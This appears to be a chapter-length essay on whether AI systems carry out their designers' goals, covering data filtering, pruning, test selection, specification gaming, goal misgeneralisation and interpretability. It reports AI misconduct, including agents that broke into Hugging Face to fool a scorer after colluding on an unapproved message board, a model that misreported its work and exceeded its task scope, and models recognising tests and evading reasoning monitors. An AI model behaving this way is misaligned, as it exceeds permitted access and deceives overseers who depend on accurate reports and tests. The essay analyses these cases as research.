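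The study also shows how easily a test can measure the wrong thing. On the original questions, which offered four answers each, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, against the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. Training models on documents full of false biology often raised their scores, perhaps because the documents focused the models on biological concepts and helped them exploit the remaining hints.

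People picked the subject and decided how strict to be, but a language model supplied the key terms. No one could read all the documents that a filter on this scale removes. The team deliberately removed too much rather than too little, and it warns that the lost text might affect a model's behaviour in ways that standard tests would miss.

A finer filter reduces this waste. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing single tokens gives a better trade-off than removing whole documents, and that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger. But it calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because the classifier identifies text about a subject, which isn't the same as text that gives a model a dangerous ability. Very capable models might also learn the ability from the few examples that the filter misses.

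### Cutting weights and losing accuracy unevenly

Developers who filter data know what subject they are removing, but those who prune weights have much less to guide them, because a single weight rarely has a meaning that anyone could approve or reject. In one simple method, developers set the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, then check whether the model still scores well. They choose how many weights to remove, which test to use and how much accuracy to give up, while an algorithm picks the weights. Pruning is usually done to make a model smaller and cheaper to run, so any change in its behaviour is a side effect.

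An average score can hide such a change. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time, both for a common group that makes up 95% of the test cases and for a rare group that makes up the other 5%. After pruning, its accuracy is still 95% for the common group but has dropped to 85% for the rare one. The overall accuracy is then

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 85% = 94.5%

The developers see overall accuracy fall by half a percentage point, while the error rate for the rare group has tripled. If pruning also raised accuracy for the common group to 95.6%, overall accuracy would be slightly higher than before, and the developers might think pruning had improved the model for everyone. Elkan's decision tree, pruned to a single label, is an extreme case.

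Styger and colleagues cite Hooker and others (2020) among work that has raised concern that models may amplify social biases. They add that people can introduce bias at several stages, including the choice of data, objective and task, and that the largest language models are too big to check by hand. Researchers who can't train such models themselves are even less likely to find every source of bias.

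The remedy for the classifier is to score each group separately and reject any pruned version whose score drops too far for any group. This protects only the groups that somebody thought to label. A compressed language model might get worse at a rarely spoken language, an old dialect or an unusual kind of legal question, while its score on a test of mostly ordinary English would hardly change.

### Models that tie on the test

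Developers can also find large differences between unpruned models. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) defines "multiplicity" as a relation between two models whose results are within an agreed margin of each other on every chosen measure of performance, but differ by more than an agreed margin on some other measure. The two maze models fit this definition.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls the problem underspecification because the data and the objective don't specify which model will come out of training.

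The choice between equally accurate models may matter a great deal to the people affected. If two models each diagnose 90 of the same 100 patients correctly, they may make the same ten mistakes or entirely different ones. In the second case, they disagree about 20 patients. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) concludes that relying on a single model in medicine exposes some patients to arbitrary predictions. Increasing the models' capability reduced disagreement when it also improved accuracy. The paper suggests using the agreement between several models to make predictions more stable.

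When several models are equally accurate, designers can pick the one that treats different groups most fairly without losing accuracy. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) lists Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) among those who have pointed out such benefits. This supports the claim that selection keeps human choice central, because the designers' values can decide which model is chosen. Designers also have a harder time blaming the algorithm for an unfair model if they had an equally accurate alternative and never looked for it.

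Adding requirements doesn't eliminate the problem, though. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* cites one result showing that large networks can still differ after designers impose extra specifications, and another showing that some multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite. Each new test makes the surviving models more alike in a respect that someone thought to test, but they can still differ in others. Most of this research concerns models that make predictions about individual cases. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the field, lists language models among the open questions.

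### A hundred candidate models

To see how much the choice of test matters, suppose a developer trains 100 candidate models, 20 of which have a serious flaw, and is willing to release any model that passes a test.

| What the test does | Flawed models that pass | Sound models that pass | Share of passing models that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 90% of flawed models and no sound ones | 2 | 80 | 2.4% |
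| Cannot detect the flaw and passes every model | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Passes all flawed models but only half the sound ones | 20 | 40 | 33% |

Selecting models with the first test lowers the chance that the released model has this flaw. With the second test, the developer could train a thousand candidates and discard most of them without lowering that chance. Making the test stricter doesn't help either, because rejecting nine models in ten for unrelated reasons still leaves about 20% of the survivors flawed.

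The third test makes matters worse because a model with the flaw is more likely to pass. OpenAI's A/B tests of the flattering GPT-4o update may have worked this way.

The outcome also depends on how often training produces the flaw. If 95 of the 100 candidates have it, the first test lets through an average of 9.5 flawed models and 5 sound ones, so about two-thirds of the models that pass are flawed. People who agree that tests catch most bad models can therefore still disagree about whether a bad one is likely to be released, because they disagree about how often training produces the wrong goals.

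A second test can help a great deal if it misses different flawed models from the first. Two of the original 20 flawed candidates passed the first test. If the second test also catches 90% of the flawed models that reach it, an average of 0.2 will remain alongside the 80 sound ones, or about 0.25% of the total. But if the two that passed the first test have learned to behave well whenever they are being tested, they will probably pass the second one too, leaving the share at 2.4%.

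### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced a choice of this kind on 28 September 2026. It said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model, because internal tests had found problems with the model's behaviour. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

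Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that the model improved on GPT-6 Astra in other ways, writing better, handling complex jobs on its own and being less prone to "model laziness". A company that selected only for usefulness would probably have released it. Jain described a trade-off between a model that respects its limits and one that keeps working when a task gets hard, and OpenAI had to choose the balance between them.

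We would expect this if AI systems carry out their designers' goals. Training produced behaviour that the designers didn't want, but they found it, and the model was never released to the public. The company was measuring the behaviour that turned out to be wrong, unlike in the case of GPT-4o's flattery.

OpenAI knew what to measure partly because earlier models had already misbehaved outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test based on that incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its intended scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in the public product, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The test is an improvement, but OpenAI could not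 have used it to prevent the Hugging Face break-in because the test was designed afterwards.

Rejecting a model also does not determine what the next one will be like. OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra in later systems and was still investigating what had caused the problems. It had halted training of its most powerful models that month after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions, though it called this a separate matter. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training resumed after the company cut off the models' internet access, and that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

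The new model passed despite a remaining fault. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on it. On most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison doesn't show whether the fault had become smaller since the rejected version. Either way, OpenAI knew about the fault and released the model, so it is a much clearer case of a designer's choice than the flattery in GPT-4o.

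According to the same report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. thezvi argues that if tests are becoming more misleading, a similar score may mean that OpenAI is losing ground. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. But if some models do behave better when they recognise a test, a test that used to catch 90% of flawed models could end up catching hardly any, and the developer would see only that more models were passing. To check for this, OpenAI could compare how often the model leaves out obstacles in tests and in ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

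## When a system reaches a goal by an unexpected route

When a test reveals behaviour that nobody expected, the designers have to decide whether it is a fault. It may be what they hoped for. It may also be specification gaming, in which the system meets the specified objective but not the designers' goal, or goal misgeneralisation, in which it skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. At move 37 of the second game it put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever play in that position. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

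AlphaGo first learned to imitate strong human players, then improved by playing against itself with the objective of winning. The part trained on human games estimated the chance of a person playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. But the program also searched ahead through possible continuations, and it chose the move based on that search. DeepMind's staff wanted AlphaGo to win by legal moves and had no preference about which ones, so the unexpected move served their goal.

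Johnson and Verdicchio explain surprise as a lack of information. That explanation fits this case well, because anyone who could run the same search would have expected a similar move. People use such methods because they can find answers that nobody has yet.

The strangeness of move 37 was not evidence that it was good. In the fourth game, Lee found a brilliant move of his own. AlphaGo replied with several moves that looked as odd as move 37 but were bad, and it lost the game.

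Designers can rarely be as relaxed about the route as they can with a Go program. The program can't do any damage outside the board, and the rules of the game already exclude most of what its designers would object to.

### Meeting the objective and missing the goal

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean the agent was racing well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and went round in circles, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20% higher on average than human players without finishing the course. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses this agent to illustrate "reward hacking", a common name for specification gaming in systems that learn from rewards.

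An example with invented numbers shows why circling can earn more points than finishing the race. Suppose an agent gets 100 points for finishing, which ends the race, and 10 points for each 5-second lap of the lagoon. In 100 seconds, an agent that only circles completes 20 laps and earns 200 points. If the finish is 40 seconds away, the agent can earn 220 points by circling for 60 seconds and then finishing.

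| Rule | Go straight to the finish | Circle for 100 seconds | Circle for 60 seconds, then finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing pays 100 | 100 | 200 | 220 |
| Finishing pays 300 | 300 | 200 | 420 |
| Finishing pays 100 and each bonus counts once | 100 | 10 | 110 |

Tripling the prize ensures that the best plan includes crossing the finish line, but the boat still wastes a minute in the lagoon first. A designer who checked only whether it finished wouldn't notice. Counting each bonus only once removes the incentive to keep circling. One lap on the way to the finish still adds 10 points, but further laps add nothing.

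*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it. The paper also points out that finding a loophole is a good sign if researchers only want to know whether an algorithm can maximise a score. The boat agent would therefore have been a success for someone testing a learning algorithm, though not for someone who wanted a racing boat.

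*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects similar stories from researchers who evolve programs by selecting the best of each generation. Simulated creatures selected for speed evolved into tall towers that moved quickly by falling over. A program meant to repair a sorting routine made it return an empty list, which counted as sorted because it contains nothing out of order.

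In another case, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant separately and deleted any that copied faster than its ancestor. The organisms evolved to recognise the test by its different inputs and to stop copying during it. When Ofria made the inputs match normal conditions, the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, at random, which gave them a chance of passing. His test had selected for organisms that could pass it and still copy faster afterwards, though none of them had planned to deceive him.

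### Health costs in place of health needs

An objective can fail to match the designers' goal even when the system does nothing that looks like a trick. American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complicated illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

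But the cost of care also depends on how much care people receive. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration, and at that threshold Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models in the same way but changed the quantity to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the group with the highest scores when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

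The original software met its objective, since it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. It might have satisfied an insurer that mainly wanted to save money, but it did not meet the goal of a hospital that wanted to help its sickest patients. The number of chronic illnesses is also only a stand-in for need, because it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed.

### Running past the coin

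In all these cases the system did well on its objective. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a different failure by giving agents the right reward in training and then changing their surroundings. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still get past the obstacles, but it used that skill to go to the wrong place.

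The agent might have been heading for the wall behind the coin instead of just going right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which suggests it was just going right. But the part of the system that estimated future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. So two parts of the system had learned different wrong goals, even though the reward used to train them was correct.

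In a maze game, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched in colour but not shape, 89% of the time. In a third game, agents earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. They occasionally tried to reach the pictures that showed the keys they were already carrying.

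Langosco and colleagues also tested whether "goal" is the right word for this kind of behaviour. In a simple grid world, they calculated how probable a policy's path would be if the policy were heading for a particular square, and how probable if it were following an arbitrary rule. When a policy kept going to the target's old location, its path was millions of times more probable on the first assumption. Another policy had memorised its moves and got stuck when the starting point changed, and the method gave only a 7% probability that it had a goal. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical outside very simple worlds.

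A little variety in training greatly improved the CoinRun agent. In one version, the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another version, in which coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level and the agent learned to find them everywhere. But small changes are not always enough. In a maze where the target was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on its location.

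### Models that learned to answer "A"

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran a similar experiment on language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on a version in which the right answer was always option A. Only correct answers earned the reward, but a model could earn it either by doing the mathematics or by always choosing A.

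The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A on 94% of questions, up from 26%. Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family mostly avoided this shift towards A, though size alone did not determine which models were vulnerable to it.

Some models still worked out the right number and then chose A. A language model acting as judge found this in 66% of answers from a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, but a simpler check for the right number put the rate at 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but the model could clearly still solve the problems.

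The habit of choosing option A also spread to other subjects. A smaller Qwen model chose A on 77% of 50 questions from a general knowledge test, up from 27%. When Mishra and colleagues offered it a choice between something harmful and honest work, it chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. They tested only one such prompt, but reversing the options shows that the model was choosing by position rather than preferring harm.

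Always choosing A is more of a habit than a goal, so the experiment is weaker evidence for learned goals than CoinRun. It still shows that a language model can learn the wrong lesson from a correct reward.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. Agents were told to use only the intended flaw and that other approaches would fail. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

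OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents gained control of servers and obtained some private data. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

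In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test and may not have considered this cheating. METR's findings a month later suggest otherwise. The agents had already found a way to work out the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject flags they had obtained improperly. They wanted to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

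METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that many had several motives, with 97 showing an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident.

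Agents also often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, but METR found no case of an agent trying to alert a person.

The agents were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the break-in did not raise their scores. They could have earned full marks by submitting what they already had.

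These conclusions about motive are provisional because METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts. Its investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

### Three readings of the break-in

People who see AI behaviour as the designers' doing can point to many human choices. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its public products, and it let some agents run for days on tasks they could not complete. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board. In a later test, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. The designers had a large influence on whether the break-in happened.

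The agents were also trying to pass a test that people had given them. But the designers' goal included a limit on how to pass it, and agents broke that limit after acknowledging that it existed. The break-in therefore did not carry out OpenAI's goal, even though OpenAI's choices made it possible.

LawZero blames such incidents on implicit agency, and OpenAI's account of training offers some support for this explanation. During a training run that contributed to the research model, complex forms of cheating became more common and training reinforced them. OpenAI also believes that agents started to communicate without permission because they had learned to collaborate in training tasks that allowed it.

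METR found that some agents agreed to experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help others. This is hard to explain as an attempt to score well, although some of these agents thought they had already spoiled their own chances and others gave in to pressure. The hundredfold drop counts against LawZero's claim that developers can't reliably suppress such drives. But it shows only that OpenAI can greatly reduce the tendency's effects in one test, not that the tendency has gone.

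A third reading is that nobody's goal accounts for the result. Different people trained the model, wrote the test, ran it and maintained the software that the agents misused. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt that software after an outage in early July. The rebuild wiped an earlier message board, but the people leading the response did not know how significant the board was.

The agents also took goals from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board. That instruction is hard to trace to any designer's wishes. But the agents also disobeyed one clear instruction about how to complete their tasks, so having too many designers can't fully explain what they did.

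### Correcting the objective and training again

Designers would not want to change anything about move 37, but they can tell the failures apart by correcting the objective, retraining the system and checking whether the behaviour disappears. The boat should stop circling when each bonus counts only once, and the hospital software selects different patients when it predicts illness instead of cost. In CoinRun, the reward already depended on reaching the coin, so the designers have to change the levels instead of the objective.

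Langosco and colleagues offer a quicker check that does not require more training. A system that is gaming its specification earns a high reward for its unwanted behaviour, as the boat did, whereas one that has learned the wrong goal earns a low reward in the new situation, as the CoinRun agent did.

By this check, the Hugging Face incident is a mixture of reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI calls it reward hacking, which describes the cheating that earned rewards in training well. In the July test, the same tendency earned the agents nothing, which looks more like goal misgeneralisation. The reward hacking may have led to the misgeneralisation, if training rewarded loopholes so often that the model kept looking for them even where they were useless.

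A behaviour can persist after designers correct the faulty objective that caused it, so they might wrongly conclude that the objective was not the cause. Mishra and colleagues trained their models for 200 more steps with the answer options shuffled. Some recovered, but two of their three smaller Qwen models still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

A behaviour may also disappear only where designers check for it, as it did with Ofria's organisms. Even if it disappears everywhere, the objective may not have been at fault. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained with a different learning method pursued the coin in the changed levels, although it received no information about rewards there. Designers who change the objective and the learning method together can't tell which change worked.

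This makes the Hugging Face case difficult to settle. OpenAI has cut off access to the research model, even for its own researchers, so METR could not run new experiments on it. The company says it is expanding its use of rewards that depend on how a model completes a task, including rewards for stopping safely when the task is impossible. OpenAI later based a test on the incident, and GPT-6 Astra got a perfect result, as we would expect if the old rewards had caused the behaviour. But Astra is a different model, and OpenAI had also changed other parts of its training, so the result does not show that correcting the rewards caused the improvement.

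## Whether designers must understand the route

Designers can sometimes find out what caused a behaviour by changing the objective and retraining, without learning how the model produces it. Whether that is enough depends on what they wanted. A taxi passenger who wants to go to the station gets what she wanted when she arrives, even if she doesn't know the streets. If she also wanted the driver to keep to the speed limit, she needs a record of the journey to check that he did. She needs to know what he was thinking only if she cares about his reasons, for example whether he slowed down because of the limit or because he saw a police car.

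AI designers can care about what a system does or about its reasons for doing it. OpenAI wanted its agents to stay inside their test, and a record of their actions was enough to show that they hadn't. But a lender may want a model that never turns anyone down because of their race, which limits the reasons the model can act on. Designers also need to know something about how a system works to predict what it will do in situations they have never observed.

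### Secrecy, expertise and scale

People call a system a "black box" for at least three reasons: a company may keep it secret, an outsider who has all the files may lack the training to read them, or the process may be too large for anyone to follow. The Allen Institute removed the secrecy around Olmo by publishing it, and an outsider who lacks training can hire an expert. Neither step makes the process small enough for anyone to follow, including the designers. Reading the larger Olmo model's 32 billion weights at one per second would take about 1,000 years.

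The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether to trust its result. Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time, so a program can be opaque to its users but clear to its programmer. He called a process "essentially" opaque if people could never follow it because of their own limits. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) recounts that Humphreys connected early neural networks with Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running many random trials. Physicists used some of these simulations even though they were inscrutable in practice.

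The comparison with physics simulations shows that people can reasonably rely on a process they can't follow. But physicists know what each step of a simulation is meant to do, even when there are too many steps to check, because they write the equations it applies, and nobody writes the equivalent for a chat assistant.

### Two networks for a hall light

A very small network shows why knowing every weight doesn't amount to an explanation. Suppose a hall has a light switch at each end, and the light should be on when exactly one switch is up. Let x and y be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. This network does the job:

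h₁ = max(0, x + y)

h₂ = max(0, x + y − 1)

light = h₁ − 2 × h₂

Here max(0, …) means the network replaces any negative result with zero. If both switches are up, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the light is off. Seven numbers define the network: five 1s, a −1 and a −2. None of them means "exactly one". To explain the network, a person has to see that it counts the switches that are up and keeps the light off when both are.

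A different network does the same job by comparing the switches:

h₁ = max(0, x − y)

h₂ = max(0, y − x)

light = h₁ + h₂

| Position of the switches | Counting network | Comparing network |
|---|---|---|
| Both down | 0 | 0 |
| One up, one down | 1 | 1 |
| Both up | 0 | 0 |
| Both replaced by dimmers, set halfway | 1 | 0 |

The two networks agree on every position of ordinary switches. If someone fits dimmers and sets both halfway, one network turns the light fully on and the other leaves it off. Anyone who knows that one network counts and the other compares could have predicted this without calculating the outputs. Johnson and Verdicchio attribute unpredictability to missing information, but a person could have all the numbers and still be surprised. With the numbers, people can calculate the answer for any case they think to try, but an explanation also helps them work out which cases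 to try.

### Kroll's case against inscrutability

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that people who call software inscrutable focus on its mechanism and overlook the decisions behind it. Somebody built the system for a purpose and decided it was good enough to use, and outsiders can examine that decision without reading the mechanism. They can ask who set the requirements, what alternatives the designers rejected and why, and how anyone knows the system meets those requirements. Kroll calls this "intensional" understanding. He adds "extensional" understanding, which comes from measuring the system's inputs, outputs and effects on people.

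His example of good practice is aviation. Engineers begin with properties that must always hold, for example that a pilot's control moves the right surface on the wing or tail. They may then fit several actuators to each surface, so that the others still work if one fails. In fields like this, developers also prepare an "assurance case", a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended.

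Kroll applies the same approach to learned models. A lender's model might give well-dressed applicants higher scores because such borrowers repay more often. Kroll would have the lender reject the model even if the correlation were strong, because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. A reviewer could test for this by changing only the description of an applicant's clothes and checking whether the score changed. The reviewer can therefore enforce a limit on which factors the model uses without inspecting its weights.

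He is also wary of asking computers to explain their answers. A system can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and people tend to trust a machine's answers too much.

Kroll admits that no audit is certain to uncover a system's whole mechanism. He also accepts that developers often apply learning methods to data without deciding what the result should capture, which he calls malpractice. But even careful developers of a chat assistant may be unable to write down everything it should do, because people use it for almost anything. The comparison with aircraft is also weaker here, because nobody can identify the part of a language model that keeps it honest, whereas engineers know which part moves an aircraft's rudder and can add a spare.

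Kroll's argument also depends on the designers' reasons for thinking a system is adequate. OpenAI had such reasons, including good A/B test results, when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but they turned out to be mistaken. Outsiders could examine and criticise those reasons, which supports Kroll's view that the company should answer for its decision. They could not, however, conclude that the model was doing what the company wanted.

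### Breeders and medicines

People learned to control many things by watching the results, long before they understood the mechanisms. Breeders produced calmer dogs and heavier cattle for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until 1971, when John Vane showed that it blocks the production of substances called prostaglandins. Breeders who got the calm dogs they wanted, and doctors who relieved headaches with aspirin before 1971, still achieved their goals.

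The comparison with dog breeding is reassuring partly because dogs are familiar. Each generation differs only a little from its parents, and breeders have a good idea of what can go wrong. They also have time to notice problems, because dogs reproduce slowly. A developer, however, can release a model to a million people in a day, and the model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

Medicines offer a better comparison, because researchers test them formally. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the drug, so a large difference between the groups is good evidence that the drug caused it, even if nobody knows how the drug works. But the result is most reliable for patients who resemble those in the trial and take the drug in the same way, and users constantly give a chat assistant tasks that its developers never tested. A model may also detect that it is being tested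 and behave differently, whereas a pill contains the same molecule inside and outside a trial.

Not knowing the mechanism also becomes a bigger problem as the number of medicines grows. Ten medicines make 45 possible pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Researchers can't run a trial on every pair, but if they know how each medicine works, they can identify which pairs are likely to be dangerous and test those first. AI agents that exchange messages pose a similar problem, because testing each agent on its own may reveal little about what a group will do.

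### Cases that nobody thought to test

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, worry about such groups of agents in *A narrowing window to understand AI*, an editorial in the 4 June 2026 issue of Science. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they call one danger "interactional opacity". Agents that mostly talk to each other could drift away from language and reasoning that people recognise, so that their behaviour still makes sense within the group but not to an observer. They use "operational opacity" to describe people being able to see a system's results but finding it increasingly hard to explain what produced them.

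Horvitz and West want people to have enough insight into models for meaningful oversight, which doesn't require understanding every weight. They think even partial understanding is valuable if it reveals a risk early. They warn that models may learn to give evaluators the answers they expect, and recommend adding tests that are closer to real use. They also worry that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

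The editorial is a warning and doesn't measure how fast this is happening, but it identifies a weakness in relying on purpose, design and testing alone. Someone who tests the hall light with ordinary switches has no reason to try a setting of one half, and more realistic tests wouldn't help until somebody fitted dimmers. Partial understanding would help, because a tester who knew that the network was counting would see that two half settings add up to one.

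A model's written reasoning can suggest cases to test, but developers report that it is becoming a less reliable guide to how their models reach answers.

In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar thinks that explanations may never catch up with the growing complexity of models, but that this matters less than it seems to because a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are wrong. That may be true of a weather forecast, which people can check against the next day's weather. His argument is less reassuring when designers want to know whether a system will stay within a limit in a situation that hasn't happened yet.

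### Explaining a system by its beliefs and goals

People may be able to understand a system without following its calculations. Political scientists explain people's votes by their preferences, not their neurons. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that some AI systems may also be easier to understand in terms of beliefs and goals than in terms of algorithms. He defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a goal as a representation of how they should be. For example, "it mistook the red light for an advertisement" explains why a self-driving car didn't stop at a junction better than a list of calculations does.

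An explanation of this kind has to identify what made the difference. List's example is a committee member who raises his arm because he intends to vote yes. The intention explains the action only if he wouldn't have raised his arm without it and would raise it again with the same intention in similar circumstances. Both conditions are about behaviour in other situations, so an experimenter can often test them without looking inside the system. The idea that the CoinRun agent wanted the coin failed such a test when the agent ran past the coin.

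List accepts that this way of explaining things can go too far. One can describe a thermostat as believing the room is too cold and wanting it warmer, but a mechanical description is simpler and works just as well. He makes the same point about a chess computer. In a more recent example, the model in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues seemed to prefer harm, but a habit of choosing option A explained its answers better.

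Critics object that a language model may have no stable beliefs or goals, since it can give inconsistent answers to different users. Following the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, List replies that accurate beliefs would help a model predict text, so training may produce them. He considers it largely an empirical question whether training has done so. He also suggests that wanting explainable AI is a reason to design systems with stable goals. LawZero, by contrast, wants to build a system that judges whether statements are true and pursues no goals.

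A system's goal may be easy to understand and still differ from its designers' goal. If METR's provisional reading is right, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly trying to fool a scorer or find solutions. This makes their behaviour easy to understand, but it also shows that they weren't doing what OpenAI wanted. Understanding a system at this level lets designers compare its goals with their own.

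### Reading and changing what is inside

Researchers can also try to find a system's beliefs and goals directly. In the image-recognition networks they studied first, some individual neurons, the network's basic units, represented recognisable things. Amodei describes a neuron that detected cars, partly by responding to wheel detectors in earlier layers. In language models, most neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas. Amodei and his colleagues call this superposition, and it allows a model to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

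Two neurons are enough to store three concepts, as long as the concepts rarely occur together:

| Concept | Activity of neuron 1 | Activity of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 1 | 0 |
| Money | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Weather | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If neuron 1 reads −0.5, the subject could be money or weather. To tell them apart, one multiplies each neuron's reading by its number in the table for a concept, then adds the two products. When the subject is money, the sum is about 1 for money and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. The neurons contain all the information, but only in combination, and nobody has the table for a real model.

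To find the combinations, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's internal activity from a few active "features" at a time. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitating, and used an AI system to label them because there were far too many for people to label. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most about 3% of them.

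Researchers have also traced how features combine into circuits. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. This is the same kind of explanation as the one for the hall light. It predicts that replacing the Texas feature with one for California would change the answer to Sacramento. But when Amodei wrote in April 2025, researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

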